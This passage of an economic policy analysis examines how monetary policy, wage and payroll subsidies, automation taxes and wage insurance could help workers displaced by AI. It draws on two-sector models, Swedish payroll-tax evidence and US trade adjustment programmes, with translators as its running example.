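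The figure of about 2 points applies only when the AI sector makes up 30 per cent of the economy. The rate cut needed for full employment is the same whatever the sector's size, but a smaller sector has fewer unemployed people to put back to work. If automation affected 1 per cent of the economy, the same equations imply that a cut of 3.34 points would raise consumer prices by about 3 per cent and lower national unemployment by only 0.04 points. No central bank would accept that trade-off, so someone planning for a single occupation should assume that the central bank won't cut rates enough to offset the job losses.

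Even with a large AI sector, a central bank would probably fall well short of restoring full employment. Brault and colleagues use a standard rule under which the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and lowers it by one point for each point of unemployment. The bank then cuts its rate by only about 0.4 points, whether AI augments or automates work. National unemployment ends at 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5 with augmentation, and at 1.1 per cent instead of 1.3 with automation.

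### How headline inflation can mislead

With augmentation, falling prices in the AI sector partly cancel out rising prices elsewhere. If the AI sector grows from 30 to 70 per cent of the economy, they cancel almost completely. Restoring full employment then leaves consumer prices about where they started, but the central bank still needs to cut rates by 1.48 points. If it doesn't, the same share of the AI sector's workers are out of a job, and headline inflation shows little of the strain between the two sectors. With automation, prices rise in both sectors, so headline inflation remains a useful warning.

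In the United States, headline inflation is currently a poor guide for a different reason. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that several Federal Reserve officials blame higher inflation on data centre construction, which has sharply increased demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose at a record pace in October. The Bank of Canada model leaves out the building boom because it holds total capital fixed. A planner therefore learns very little from rapidly rising consumer prices about whether translators' pay is adjusting, and should look at wages and vacancies in the occupation instead.

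### Do low interest rates keep people in declining jobs?

Brault and colleagues warn that low interest rates could delay the changes that automation requires. If machines have permanently taken over some of a sector's tasks, the sector needs fewer workers, and a central bank that uses low rates to keep everyone employed there may only postpone some workers' move to other jobs. Augmentation doesn't create this problem in the model, because the sector eventually needs as many workers as before.

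Guerrieri and colleagues found that lower interest rates could either slow or speed up workers' moves from a shrinking sector to a growing one. Lower rates make jobs easier to find in the shrinking sector, so fewer people leave it, but they also push up wages in the growing sector, which attracts people. The moves slow down if wages are completely rigid and speed up if wages can rise but not fall. Guerrieri and colleagues left the question of which effect is stronger in practice to later research.

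Wages can rise in the Bank of Canada model too, so a delay is worth watching for but far from certain. Much depends on whether growing firms would hire the people who need to move. Higher pay for electricians won't draw in many translators, because they would need years of training first.

When workers move to other work, the economy can adjust with much less inflation. When Brault and colleagues let workers change sector at no cost, the rate cut needed for full employment fell from 1.48 to 0.44 points with augmentation, and from 3.34 to 1.05 with automation. Guerrieri and colleagues add that people move less than would be best for everyone, because they have no reason to count the benefits to others. Someone who leaves a shrinking sector makes it easier for those who stay to find work, and also eases the shortage of workers elsewhere. In one of their examples, a subsidy for moving eliminated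 unemployment with much less inflation.

When capital can move between sectors, it flows out of the AI sector under augmentation, and the cut needed falls to 1.06 points. Under automation, it flows into the AI sector and becomes scarce elsewhere, which raises the cut needed to 4.09 points.

A central bank also has to tell structural change apart from ordinary economic weakness. In an earlier paper, *AI Paradox* (2026), Brault, Haghighi and Yang describe doing this in real time as the central challenge for monetary policy. Planners have the same difficulty. If translators can't find work because the whole economy is weak, many may return to translating in a year or two, but if the tasks are permanently lost, some will never return.

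### What the two models leave out

In these models, wages and prices are rigid for one period and fully flexible after that. Under the Bank of Canada settings, a period is about a year. The models therefore assume that any unemployment caused by rigidity ends after about a year, so neither can be used to test the claim in Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's 1996 model that low inflation permanently raises unemployment, or to show what happens when employers freeze pay for seven years.

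In the main version of the Bank of Canada model, neither workers nor capital can move between sectors. This may be roughly true for the first few months after a shock, and Fan's finding that few people switch occupations suggests it could hold for longer. The versions with free movement are a better guide to later years, although real workers can't change occupations so easily.

Both models also treat the country as one large household that shares its income. An unemployed translator therefore loses nothing personally, so the models can't show how long any one person is out of work or how much support they need. In the models, spending responds to interest rates immediately, whereas in reality it takes many months. The rate cuts of 1.48 and 3.34 points are useful for comparing two kinds of AI, but they aren't forecasts. The broader conclusion, that one interest rate can't fix unemployment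 in one sector without raising prices in others, depends much less on these details.

### The case for and against a higher inflation target

The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada both aim for 2 per cent inflation. If real wages elsewhere grew by 1 per cent a year, a 20 per cent fall in relative pay would take 7.5 years of frozen pay at 2 per cent inflation, but 4.6 years at 4 per cent. Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's 1996 estimates support keeping inflation well above zero, although they provide less evidence on raising it from 2 per cent to 4.

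Guerrieri and colleagues' model supports letting inflation go above target only for a while after a single large shift in demand. The argument for a permanently higher target depends on such shifts continuing to occur, as they do in the 1996 model. AI might cause this if it reduces the value of work in one occupation after another for decades.

Higher inflation hurts workers whose pay lags behind prices, as Hurst, Patterson and colleagues found for many people who stayed at one firm in 2021–2024. It also brings losses sooner for translators who keep their jobs. In the example above, their frozen pay loses 16 per cent of its purchasing power in 4.6 years with a 4 per cent inflation target, compared with 14 per cent in 7.5 years with a 2 per cent target. Higher inflation mainly benefits people whom employers would otherwise not have hired.

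Inflation also helps a declining occupation only if it raises wages elsewhere. In Guerrieri and colleagues' model it does, because it comes from growing firms bidding up pay. Inflation caused by expensive chips or oil raises the cost of living without necessarily raising wages.

The benefits of going above 2 per cent are also doubtful. Elsby's work suggests that even zero inflation would do much less harm than the 1996 model implies, and in Akerlof, Perry and Dickens's 2000 model, unemployment is usually lowest when inflation is between 1.5 and 3 per cent. By August 2026, American inflation had been above the Fed's goal for more than five and a half years, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*. Raising the target now could also convince people that the Fed had given up on controlling inflation, and they might expect still more of it.

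The case against raising the inflation target to 4 per cent seems stronger for now. The evidence gives good reason to avoid inflation near zero, but AI alone is a weak reason to raise the target that far, particularly when helping people change jobs could achieve some of the same adjustment without making everyone else's pay worth less.

### What central bankers have said about AI and jobs

Several officials have described much the same problem as the two-sector models. In February 2026, Fed governor Lisa Cook said in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom might not mean the economy had spare capacity. If so, lower interest rates might be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. She thought education, workforce and other policies might address that unemployment in a more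 targeted way.

Another Fed governor, Michael Barr, set out scenarios for AI and the labour market in May 2025 and returned to them the following February. Barr (2026) described three in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* AI might spread gradually, so that most workers have time to retrain. It might produce a "jobless boom", with soaring layoffs and many people unable to find work. Or progress might stall, and the main danger would then be to the financial system. He judged that the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption best. He also cautioned that the AI boom wouldn't justify lower interest rates, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed’s Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* (2026).

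Some central bank officials do not expect lasting unemployment. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in March that new technologies create more jobs than they destroy, although the transition might be hard for young people leaving college (investingLive, *More from Feds Williams*, 2026). Michelle Alexopoulos of the Bank of Canada similarly said that computers changed work over many years without reducing the number of jobs (Advisor.ca, *Bank of Canada expects limited job losses in AI transformation*).

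Her colleague Tiff Macklem, the bank's governor, said in a speech quoted by The Logic that monetary policy "will not be at the centre of the action" during structural change, and that his priority would be to keep inflation at 2 per cent. Carolyn Rogers, the senior deputy governor, argued that central banks shouldn't add inflation to a period of disruption, according to MPA's *Bank of Canada warns AI boom could leave smaller firms behind*. Rogers's view is nearly the opposite of Guerrieri and colleagues' advice, though she was describing a general aim and they were describing the best response in a model.

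During 2026, the Fed shifted its focus from jobs to prices. In July, with unemployment at 4.2 per cent, Cook said the risks from inflation now exceeded the risks to employment, according to ANI's *Fed's Cook* (2026). The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September. Soon afterwards, Cook named the inflation caused by building AI infrastructure as one of her main worries for 2027. She still expects productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years, as Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*.

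The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has been more hopeful that AI will let the economy grow quickly without inflation, which could allow lower interest rates. But in November he too acknowledged that AI might cause widespread job losses, and said that Fed staff were studying different scenarios. Rugaber reports that many of his colleagues were by then signalling support for further rate increases, possibly as soon as December. The vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell, because firms would want to borrow more to invest.

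These are opinions about an uncertain future, and officials may change their minds if unemployment rises. But it would be unwise for a plan that starts in 2027 to count on falling interest rates to create jobs for displaced workers.

### Running the plan with low, middle and high inflation

A planner can't predict inflation years ahead, but can test a plan against several possible rates. Each inflation rate needs a separate figure for wage growth, because wages and prices don't always move together. The table uses the earlier example of an occupation of 100,000 people whose relative pay has to fall by 20 per cent. The labour-demand elasticity is 0.5, and pay is completely frozen. The wage and price figures are illustrative.

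| Scenario | Inflation | Wage growth elsewhere | Years to adjust | Loss of purchasing power on frozen pay | Job-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low inflation, weak economy | 1% | 2% | 11.3 | 11% | 61,000 |
| Low inflation, productivity boom | 1% | 4% | 5.7 | 6% | 31,000 |
| Middle | 2% | 3% | 7.5 | 14% | 41,000 |
| High inflation, wages keep up | 4% | 5% | 4.6 | 16% | 25,000 |
| High inflation, wages lag | 4% | 3% | 7.5 | 26% | 41,000 |

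Low inflation is a serious problem for the occupation if wages elsewhere are also growing slowly. If AI lowers prices by making the whole economy more productive, pay can adjust fairly quickly even with 1 per cent inflation. But that productivity growth might reduce the value of translation further, so the planner should test a larger required fall in that scenario, such as 30 per cent.

When prices rise quickly and wages lag, the adjustment takes as long as in the middle scenario, but people on frozen pay lose almost twice as much purchasing power. Employers may then have to give raises to maintain morale before the adjustment is complete. If wages elsewhere grow by 5 per cent a year, a raise of 1 per cent a year extends the adjustment from 4.6 to 5.7 years. If they grow by 2 per cent, the same raise doubles it to almost 23 years.

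Running the plan once with average inflation or wage figures would underestimate the expected adjustment time. If 2 per cent and 5 per cent wage growth are equally likely, their average of 3.5 per cent gives an adjustment time of 6.5 years. Calculating the adjustment time at each rate and then averaging gives 7.9 years, because slow wage growth adds more years than fast wage growth saves.

Each scenario also needs an assumption about hiring in other occupations. Guerrieri and colleagues cite evidence that shifts in demand between industries raise unemployment during recessions but have no apparent effect during expansions. A planner should therefore run the high-inflation scenarios twice, once with steady hiring elsewhere and once with the weaker hiring that would follow if the central bank raised rates sharply. Relative pay might adjust in under five years in both cases, but displaced workers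 could take much longer to find new jobs when hiring is weaker.

The planner can use each quarterly release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Employment Cost Index to check which scenario is closest to current conditions. In September 2026, wages were growing by 3.1 per cent and consumer prices by 3.7 per cent, so the United States was closest to the scenario of high inflation with lagging wages.

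## Lowering the cost of employing people without cutting their pay

A government can make workers cheaper to employ without waiting for wages elsewhere to rise. If it pays part of a publisher's wage bill or cuts its payroll taxes, a translator's salary can stay at $60,000 while the publisher spends less. Nobody takes a pay cut, so this avoids the damage to morale that the employers Bewley interviewed feared.

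The case for a subsidy is clearest where the wage floor binds. In the standard theory of competitive labour markets, a payroll-tax cut leads employers to bid up pay by about as much as the tax fell, so employing someone costs about as much as before. Where the floor binds, pay is already higher than employers would choose, so they have no reason to bid it up until the subsidy has closed the gap. The money also has to go to the employer, because a payment to the translator would leave the publisher's costs unchanged.

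### Closing a 25 per cent gap

Suppose the market-clearing salary for translators, at which everyone who wants the work can find a job, is $48,000, but employers pay $60,000. A subsidy of $12,000 per translator, or 20 per cent of the salary paid, closes the gap. If employers freeze pay while wages elsewhere keep growing by 3.1 per cent a year, the subsidy can shrink as the market-clearing salary rises.

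| Year | Market-clearing salary | Frozen salary | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48,000 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $51,022 | $60,000 | $8,978 |
| 5 | $54,235 | $60,000 | $5,765 |
| 7 | $57,649 | $60,000 | $2,351 |
| 8 | $59,436 | $60,000 | $564 |
| 9 | $61,279 | $60,000 | None |

The subsidy costs about $52,000 per translator over the eight years. But a subsidy weakens an employer's reason to freeze pay. If the publisher gives raises of 1 per cent a year and the government keeps covering the gap, the subsidy lasts eleven years and costs $76,000. Announcing the yearly amounts in advance is therefore safer than letting them follow actual pay.

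The subsidy shrinks only if AI causes a single drop in the market wage. If the market's relative wage keeps falling by 3 per cent a year, the subsidy stays at about $12,000 a year for as long as the decline continues, which comes to $120,000 per translator over a decade.

Most of the money also goes to jobs that would have existed anyway. In the earlier example of 100,000 people and an elasticity of 0.5, employers would keep about 89,400 without a subsidy. Subsidising everyone costs $1.2 billion in the first year and adds 10,600 jobs, or about $114,000 per additional job. With an elasticity of 1, each additional job costs $60,000, which is still a full salary.

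### Sweden's tax cut for young workers

The best evidence on a large subsidy of this kind comes from Sweden, where employers normally pay a 31.4 per cent tax on wages. In 2007 the government cut the rate for workers aged 19 to 25. By 2009 the rate was 15.5 per cent for everyone up to 26, which made young workers 12 per cent cheaper to employ. The cut covered existing jobs as well as new ones, and payroll software applied it automatically.

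Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found no difference in take-home pay between workers just below and just above the age limit. This was true even among new hires, so rigid pay for existing staff cannot explain the result. The researchers suspect that firms wanted to treat colleagues equally, which fits the internal pay structure that Bewley described.

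However, workers received some of the money. Firms with many young employees raised pay for all their staff, relative to firms with fewer. Older staff who had never qualified for the tax cut gained about 2.6 per cent. Average pay at these firms rose by 1.9 per cent, which offset most of their 2.4 per cent advantage in labour costs. They still hired more people and invested more, particularly if they had found it hard to borrow. Firms may therefore have created some of the new jobs because they had more cash, rather than because labour was cheaper.

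The effect on employment grew slowly. *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) finds that the tax cut raised the employment rate of 20- to 26-year-olds in the labour force by 2.3 percentage points in 2010–2013 and by 4.4 points in 2014–2015. A new government then repealed the cut, partly because it thought the cut had created too few jobs for the money. By June 2016 employers were paying the full rate again, which raised the cost of employing young workers by 14 per cent.

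Youth employment did not fall back after the repeal. In 2016–2018 it was 6.3 points higher than the comparison with older workers would predict. Young people gain more than others when the economy improves. After adjusting for this, Saez and colleagues found an effect of 3 to 3.5 points in the last years of the tax cut and slightly more than 3 points after repeal. It is fairly clear that the gains lasted at least three years, but less clear that they kept growing.

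Employers may have learned that young workers were more useful than they had assumed. The share of job adverts that discouraged young applicants, for example by setting a minimum age, fell after the reform and stayed lower. This explanation is tentative because the share fell by only about 0.4 percentage points, and a law against age discrimination that took effect in 2009 could also have contributed.

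Saez and colleagues estimated that each additional year of employment cost about $114,000 in lost tax revenue in 2010–2013, but $59,000 when they included later gains, some of them among people who had grown too old to qualify. Even so, the early figures imply that about 97 per cent of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway.

A similar tax cut might not work as well for junior jobs exposed to AI. It is encouraging that the Swedish gains were larger in regions with high youth unemployment, and that people kept their advantage as they got older. But AI had not made young Swedes' work less valuable, so employers who took them on had a good reason to keep them at full cost, whereas a publisher with little junior work left does not. The Swedish gains also came mainly from firms keeping young workers longer, which does little for people no firm will hire.

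A payroll-tax cut can therefore suit a lasting fall in demand if pay has time to adjust before the cut ends. In the United States, however, it would be too small to close a 20 per cent gap. Employers there pay 7.65 per cent in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most salaries, so abolishing these taxes for an occupation would lower the cost of employing someone by only about 7 per cent.

### Subsidising only new hires

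A hiring subsidy wastes less because it does not pay for people who already have jobs. Suppose 15 per cent of the 100,000 translators leave each year, so employers need 15,000 newcomers to maintain the workforce. Paying $12,000 for each newcomer costs $180 million in the first year, compared with $1.2 billion for subsidising all 100,000 translators. Without the subsidy, the occupation would be about 9,200 people short by the end of the year, so roughly six in ten of the subsidised jobs would not otherwise exist.

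A one-year subsidy would probably not be enough, though. An employer who expects a translator to stay for three years will also consider the $10,512 gap in the second year and the $8,978 gap in the third. Covering all three years costs about $31,500 per hire. The scheme also needs to stop firms from replacing existing staff with subsidised newcomers, for example by paying only firms whose total headcount has not fallen.

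Sweden had a hiring subsidy called New Start Jobs at the same time as its youth tax cut. It removed the whole payroll tax for people who had been out of work for at least a year, or six months if they were aged 20 to 25. This lowered their cost to an employer by about 24 per cent, twice as much as the youth tax cut. Only about 2 per cent of workers took part, partly because few people qualified. A subsidy that requires long unemployment also comes late for graduates trying to enter an occupation that has stopped hiring.

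Hiring subsidies suit a temporary fall in demand, when employers are reluctant to recruit but will need people again soon. They can also help after a lasting fall if the payments continue until the wage gap closes or the new employee's work becomes valuable enough to justify the salary.

### Short-time work

Under short-time work, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany and several other European countries used it widely in the 2009 recession and again during the pandemic.

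Suppose the publisher has ten translators but only enough work for eight. It moves all ten to a four-day week and pays each of them $48,000. If the government replaces 60 per cent of the lost $12,000, each translator receives $55,200 and the government pays $72,000 a year. Paying two laid-off translators benefits at 60 per cent of their old salaries would cost the same. Short-time work is therefore good value if the publisher would otherwise have made the layoffs. If the publisher would have kept all ten on full pay until business recovered, the $72,000 saves no jobs.

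The scheme suits a temporary fall in demand, because the publisher keeps experienced staff and avoids recruiting again later. It is a poor response to a lasting fall, because the hourly wage stays the same and the gap between pay and the value of the work remains. When the scheme ends, the publisher still has two more translators than it needs. A few months on the scheme could, however, give people time to look for other jobs before they lose their current ones.

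### Linking pay to profits

If part of a salary depends on the firm's profits, labour costs fall in a bad year without a change in the base wage. A publisher that usually pays a translator $50,000 plus a $10,000 profit share pays 17 per cent less when profits disappear. This helps in a recession, but a publisher that uses AI well will probably be more profitable, so translators' profit shares could rise just as their work becomes less valuable.

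The economist Martin Weitzman argued in the 1980s that profit-sharing also encourages hiring in good years. Suppose translators receive a base of $48,000 plus a fixed fraction of profits, which brings their total pay to $60,000. The owners gain from hiring another translator whenever the extra work brings in more than $48,000, because the newcomer's profit share comes out of the same pool as everyone else's. In principle this closes the gap without public money, even after a lasting fall in demand. But existing translators have reason to object, since each newcomer reduces their shares.

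The main difficulty is moving from salaries to profit sharing. Replacing $12,000 of guaranteed salary with an uncertain profit share is a cut in base pay, which employers avoid. The publisher could instead freeze base pay and give future raises as profit shares, but base pay would then take as long to adjust as in an ordinary freeze. In most occupations, employers would also be starting from almost nothing, because bonuses are such a small part of pay. If the government encouraged the change with tax relief, much of the money would go to firms that already paid bonuses or simply relabelled part of their salaries.

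### A case for subsidies that does not depend on rigid pay

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) concludes that governments should subsidise jobs at risk from AI, but for a reason unrelated to wage floors. In its model, AI improves by learning from people who use it at work. When an employer replaces a worker, AI everywhere improves more slowly, but the employer doesn't take this into account.

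Firms and workers in the model can renegotiate pay whenever AI becomes able to do the job. The firm replaces the worker only if AI is worth more to it than the combined gain to firm and worker from continuing the employment. Finding a new job takes time, so people are unemployed even though wages are flexible.

AI's capability grows at the rate μH − δ, where H is the share of people in work, μ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast its performance deteriorates. As AI replaces workers, it has fewer people to learn from, and its progress stops when H falls to δ/μ. With Wang and Wong's figures, δ/μ is 0.462/0.632, so employment falls from 95 to 73 per cent of the workforce. About half of the fall happens within five years.

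The best subsidy for each job equals the value of what AI learns from it. This subsidy rises over time as AI becomes more capable, whereas one that offsets a wage floor should shrink. The best subsidy raises welfare by 26.6 per cent at first and by 52.1 per cent after two decades, mainly because firms create more vacancies and AI improves faster. Firms still replace workers, which Wang and Wong consider desirable in the long run, so the result does not support protecting particular jobs. They call the subsidy "constrained optimal", meaning that it achieves the best outcome possible given that people need time to find work.

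These numbers are too fragile for planning. The learning rate comes from a figure of 0.001 that is common in machine-learning software, where values range from 0.0001 to 0.01. Using 0.002 instead would lower long-run employment to 37 per cent by the same formula. The argument is more interesting than the numbers, but it applies only to the extent that AI learns from people doing the subsidised jobs. Developers also improve AI in ways that don't need translators, which weakens the case.

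### Slowing automation when displaced workers cannot borrow

A tax on automation is another way to make people cheaper relative to machines. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue for a temporary tax, even if the government does not care about inequality. Their argument depends on three assumptions: displaced workers are slow to find new occupations, they can borrow little in the meantime, and the government cannot fully compensate them.

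A displaced translator might earn $30,000 now but expect to earn $50,000 in a few years. If she can't borrow against that future income, an extra dollar today is worth much more to her than one later. Firms that automate compare present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, so they ignore how badly timed her loss is. Slower automation gives workers like her more income while they look for other work.

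In the version of the model that matches American data, the best tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8 per cent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.2 per cent.

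Wages are flexible in this model too, so its case for intervention would hold even if employers cut pay freely. But Beraja and Zorzi based the speed of automation on changes in occupational wages since 1980, and AI may spread much faster. Faster displacement would make the lack of credit more painful, but a tax that takes a decade to reach its peak might also come too late.

Compensation could replace the tax. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 to the average affected worker would help these workers as much as the tax would. They consider this expensive because the total would far exceed what the United States spends on similar help for workers displaced by trade. The next measures, including wage insurance, pay displaced workers directly, and the better they work, the weaker the case for slowing automation.

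Firms buy much of their AI as a service when they need it, so a tax on investment in machines could miss it. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that focuses on workers, suggests a "token tax" to slow the use of AI. AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a small piece of text. Such a tax would also raise costs for translators who use AI to work faster, because it would apply whether AI helps workers or replaces them.

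### Do subsidies keep people in declining work?

A subsidy can keep people in an occupation they would be better off leaving. If translators' work is worth $48,000 a year and some of them could earn $52,000 elsewhere after a short course, a subsidised $60,000 salary gives them no reason to take the course. A wage freeze already has this effect on existing staff, and a subsidy extends it to newcomers, who may spend years learning a job that will not last.

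Tying the subsidy to a person rather than an occupation reduces the problem. Young Swedes could take their lower tax rate to any employer, so the policy did not favour declining work. But little of the money from a subsidy for all young workers would go to the occupation with the wage gap, so the cost per translating job would be very high.

Asriyan (2026) raises a more general objection, using a model of the automation of junior work. Junior pay falls and more of a career's earnings come later, so fewer people enter careers that depend on experience, and experienced workers eventually become scarce. In the model, this scarcity doesn't justify subsidising junior jobs, because the transition is efficient in the economist's sense that no policy can help some people without harming others. For instance, people who are already experienced benefit from higher senior pay and never had to accept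 the lower junior pay.

That result is a reason to expect that a subsidy for juniors would leave some people worse off, but it does not settle whether the subsidy is worthwhile. In Asriyan's model, junior pay falls when the work loses value. If a wage floor keeps pay from falling, some young people who would accept the lower wage can't get a job, and hiring them may bring gains that the model leaves out.

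### The bargaining-power objection

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) of the Economic Policy Institute argue that governments should strengthen workers' bargaining position instead of designing policies specifically for AI. They blame slow wage growth since 1979 on weaker unions, a minimum wage that fell behind prices and long periods of high unemployment. In the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity grew quickly, unemployment was low and most workers' pay rose well.

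They also describe how employers in the mid-2010s used software to reject applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. Banning the software would have helped some of those applicants but left other unemployed people without work, because there were too few jobs overall. Subsidies could have the same effect. If firms hire a subsidised translator instead of an unsubsidised editor, the number of jobs does not change. Saez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect whether workers in other age groups lose out in this way.

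The Economic Policy Institute's *AI* (2026), a collection of its articles, gives another reason to doubt that AI-exposed jobs are the right target. Elise Gould and Joe Fast found that unemployment had risen by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without degrees, although graduates' jobs are much more exposed to AI. They attribute the rise to a general fall in hiring, which supports policies that raise hiring across the economy. But the payroll data show a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, which suggests that some young people face an additional problem.

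The disagreement is partly about how employers set pay. Where an employer has the power to pay people less than their work is worth, a subsidy may add to its profits, and a higher wage need not reduce employment. Where a wage floor binds, higher pay widens the gap and lengthens the adjustment. A planner can look for signs of each. An employer that struggles to fill vacancies at the pay it offers may be paying too little. A floor is binding if the employer turns away many qualified applicants and would hire more of them at a lower salary.

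The Institute's advice is therefore most convincing in occupations where AI makes workers more productive, because stronger bargaining can help them share the gains. It is less convincing for translators whose work has lost value. Bargaining also affects what a subsidy achieves, since the Swedish tax cut raised colleagues' pay in a country where collective agreements cover most employees. Better unemployment insurance, which Bivens and Zipperer also favour, helps people without raising the cost of hiring them.

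### When AI is cheaper than any subsidised wage

Subsidies fail when matching the price of AI would take more money than a government could reasonably spend. In the earlier example, translating a document takes four hours and costs $100. To compete with a corrected AI draft at $50, the translator would need a subsidy of $12.50 an hour, or $26,000 over a full working year. If customers accept an uncorrected draft for $2, the subsidy would have to be $24.50 an hour, or about $51,000 a year, which is 98 per cent of the translator's salary.

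A tax on AI works no better here. It would have to add $98 to the $2 draft to match the translator's price, which would give clients a strong reason to buy their drafts from abroad. In this case, a government can help the translator more cheaply by paying for living costs and training, and leaving the work to AI.

The cost also depends on which version of the job the government subsidises. A translator earns $20 an hour correcting machine drafts, so bringing their pay back to $25 takes a subsidy of $5 an hour. This is less than half of what it costs to keep someone translating without a machine. The smaller subsidy supports work that clients still need a person to do, for as long as they need it.

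## Supporting workers who lose or change jobs

If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, as the payroll data suggest, many of the people AI harms will not have lost a job. In the earlier example, where an occupation has 100,000 people and 15 per cent turnover, employers stop hiring for about seven months. More than 9,000 people who would normally have joined the occupation have to look elsewhere, and a programme open only to people who have been laid off helps none of them.

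Unemployment insurance in the United States replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time after they lose a job through no fault of their own. A graduate looking for a first job as a translator has no lost pay to replace. The Washington research organisation Equitable Growth warns in *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* that millions of workers whom AI may affect will get no benefits unless the rules change.

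People who leave voluntarily usually don't qualify either, although each translator who moves to other work saves the publisher a layoff or lets it start hiring again sooner. A planner could therefore open training and job-search help to people who have lost a job in the occupation, people still in it who want to leave, and people who recently trained for it and can't find work in it.

### How wage insurance works

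Unemployment benefits stop when someone finds a job, even if the new job pays much less. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde, 2007) proposes filling this gap for long-serving workers with wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time.

The United States ran such a scheme within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, describe the version that began in 2009. It worked as follows, apart from slightly higher money limits in the first two years:

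1. The Department of Labor certified that trade had caused the layoffs at a workplace.
2. A worker from that workplace found a new job at lower pay and was at least 50 by then.
3. The new job paid no more than $50,000 a year before tax.
4. The government paid the worker up to half of the difference between the old and new wages.
5. Payments ended after two years, or sooner if they reached a total of $10,000.

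The two years of wage insurance began when the worker started the new job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Unemployment benefits last 26 weeks in most states, so someone who took a year to find work had about 18 months left.

A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received half the difference, or $5,000 a year. If one of the publisher's translators had moved from $60,000 to $45,000, the payments would have been $7,500 a year and would have reached the $10,000 limit after 16 months. The earnings limit was harsher because it could rule out payments entirely. With a new job at $50,000, the translator would have received $55,000 a year including the payments, but a job at $51,000 would have brought no payments. A software engineer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $100,000 would also have received no payments. A scheme for AI-exposed office work would need a higher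 earnings limit, and payments that shrink gradually near it.

Workers who lose their jobs today cannot join the American scheme, Trade Adjustment Assistance. According to the Department of Labor's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme entered "phase-out termination" on 1 July 2022, and the department can no longer certify new groups of workers. To qualify, people must have lost their jobs, or faced losing them, by 30 June 2022. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) shows that a bill to revive the programme has been with the House Committee on Ways and Means since March. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January.

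### What wage insurance achieved

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the scheme's effects. Someone who lost a job just after turning 50 is much like someone who lost one just before, but only the older worker qualified straight away. The researchers linked the government's trade petitions to employment records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

A simple comparison at age 50 would understate the effect, because disability benefits also become easier to get at that age, and some people then stop working. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at firms whose petitions the department had rejected. Workers there faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting the second comparison from the first leaves the effect of wage insurance.

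Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the two years after displacement than workers just too young to qualify. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments. That was about a quarter more than the younger group's average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, as eligible workers' first spell without a job was about three months shorter.

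Wage insurance gives people a reason to search harder and to accept lower offers. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that this left eligible workers in worse-paid jobs. Their explanation is that wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning to work quickly makes up for being less choosy. They also calculate that the scheme paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

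This is strong evidence for people aged about 50 in a small scheme. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of new claimants of unemployment benefits were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, more people would compete for the same vacancies, and employers might offer less because they knew the government would make up part of the difference. A scheme that large might not pay for itself, as the small one did.

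A scheme's rules also affect how well it works. A Canadian trial that offered to cover 75 per cent of the gap between old and new pay, but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, had only modest effects. A German scheme required people to apply before they started the new job, and few took part. In the American scheme, over 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded them.

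Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had hoped it would also help people move into growing industries. This is a serious limitation if AI keeps improving, because someone who moves from one customer-service job to another may soon lose the new job too.

Wage insurance encourages translators who have left the publisher to take a $45,000 job somewhere else. It doesn't lower the minimum the publisher is willing to pay. If that minimum is $60,000, payments to former translators don't change the publisher's costs or give it a reason to hire. The scheme only works if other employers have vacancies at $45,000. If they also keep pay too high and leave posts empty, wage insurance will bring them more applicants without creating more jobs. A new graduate has no previous wage to insure, so the scheme does nothing for people who can't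 get into the occupation.

### Longer unemployment benefits

A translator who earned $60,000 may spend months looking for another translating job at that salary while publishers are hardly hiring. Unemployment benefits provide income during that search, and wage insurance gives the translator a reason to consider other work.

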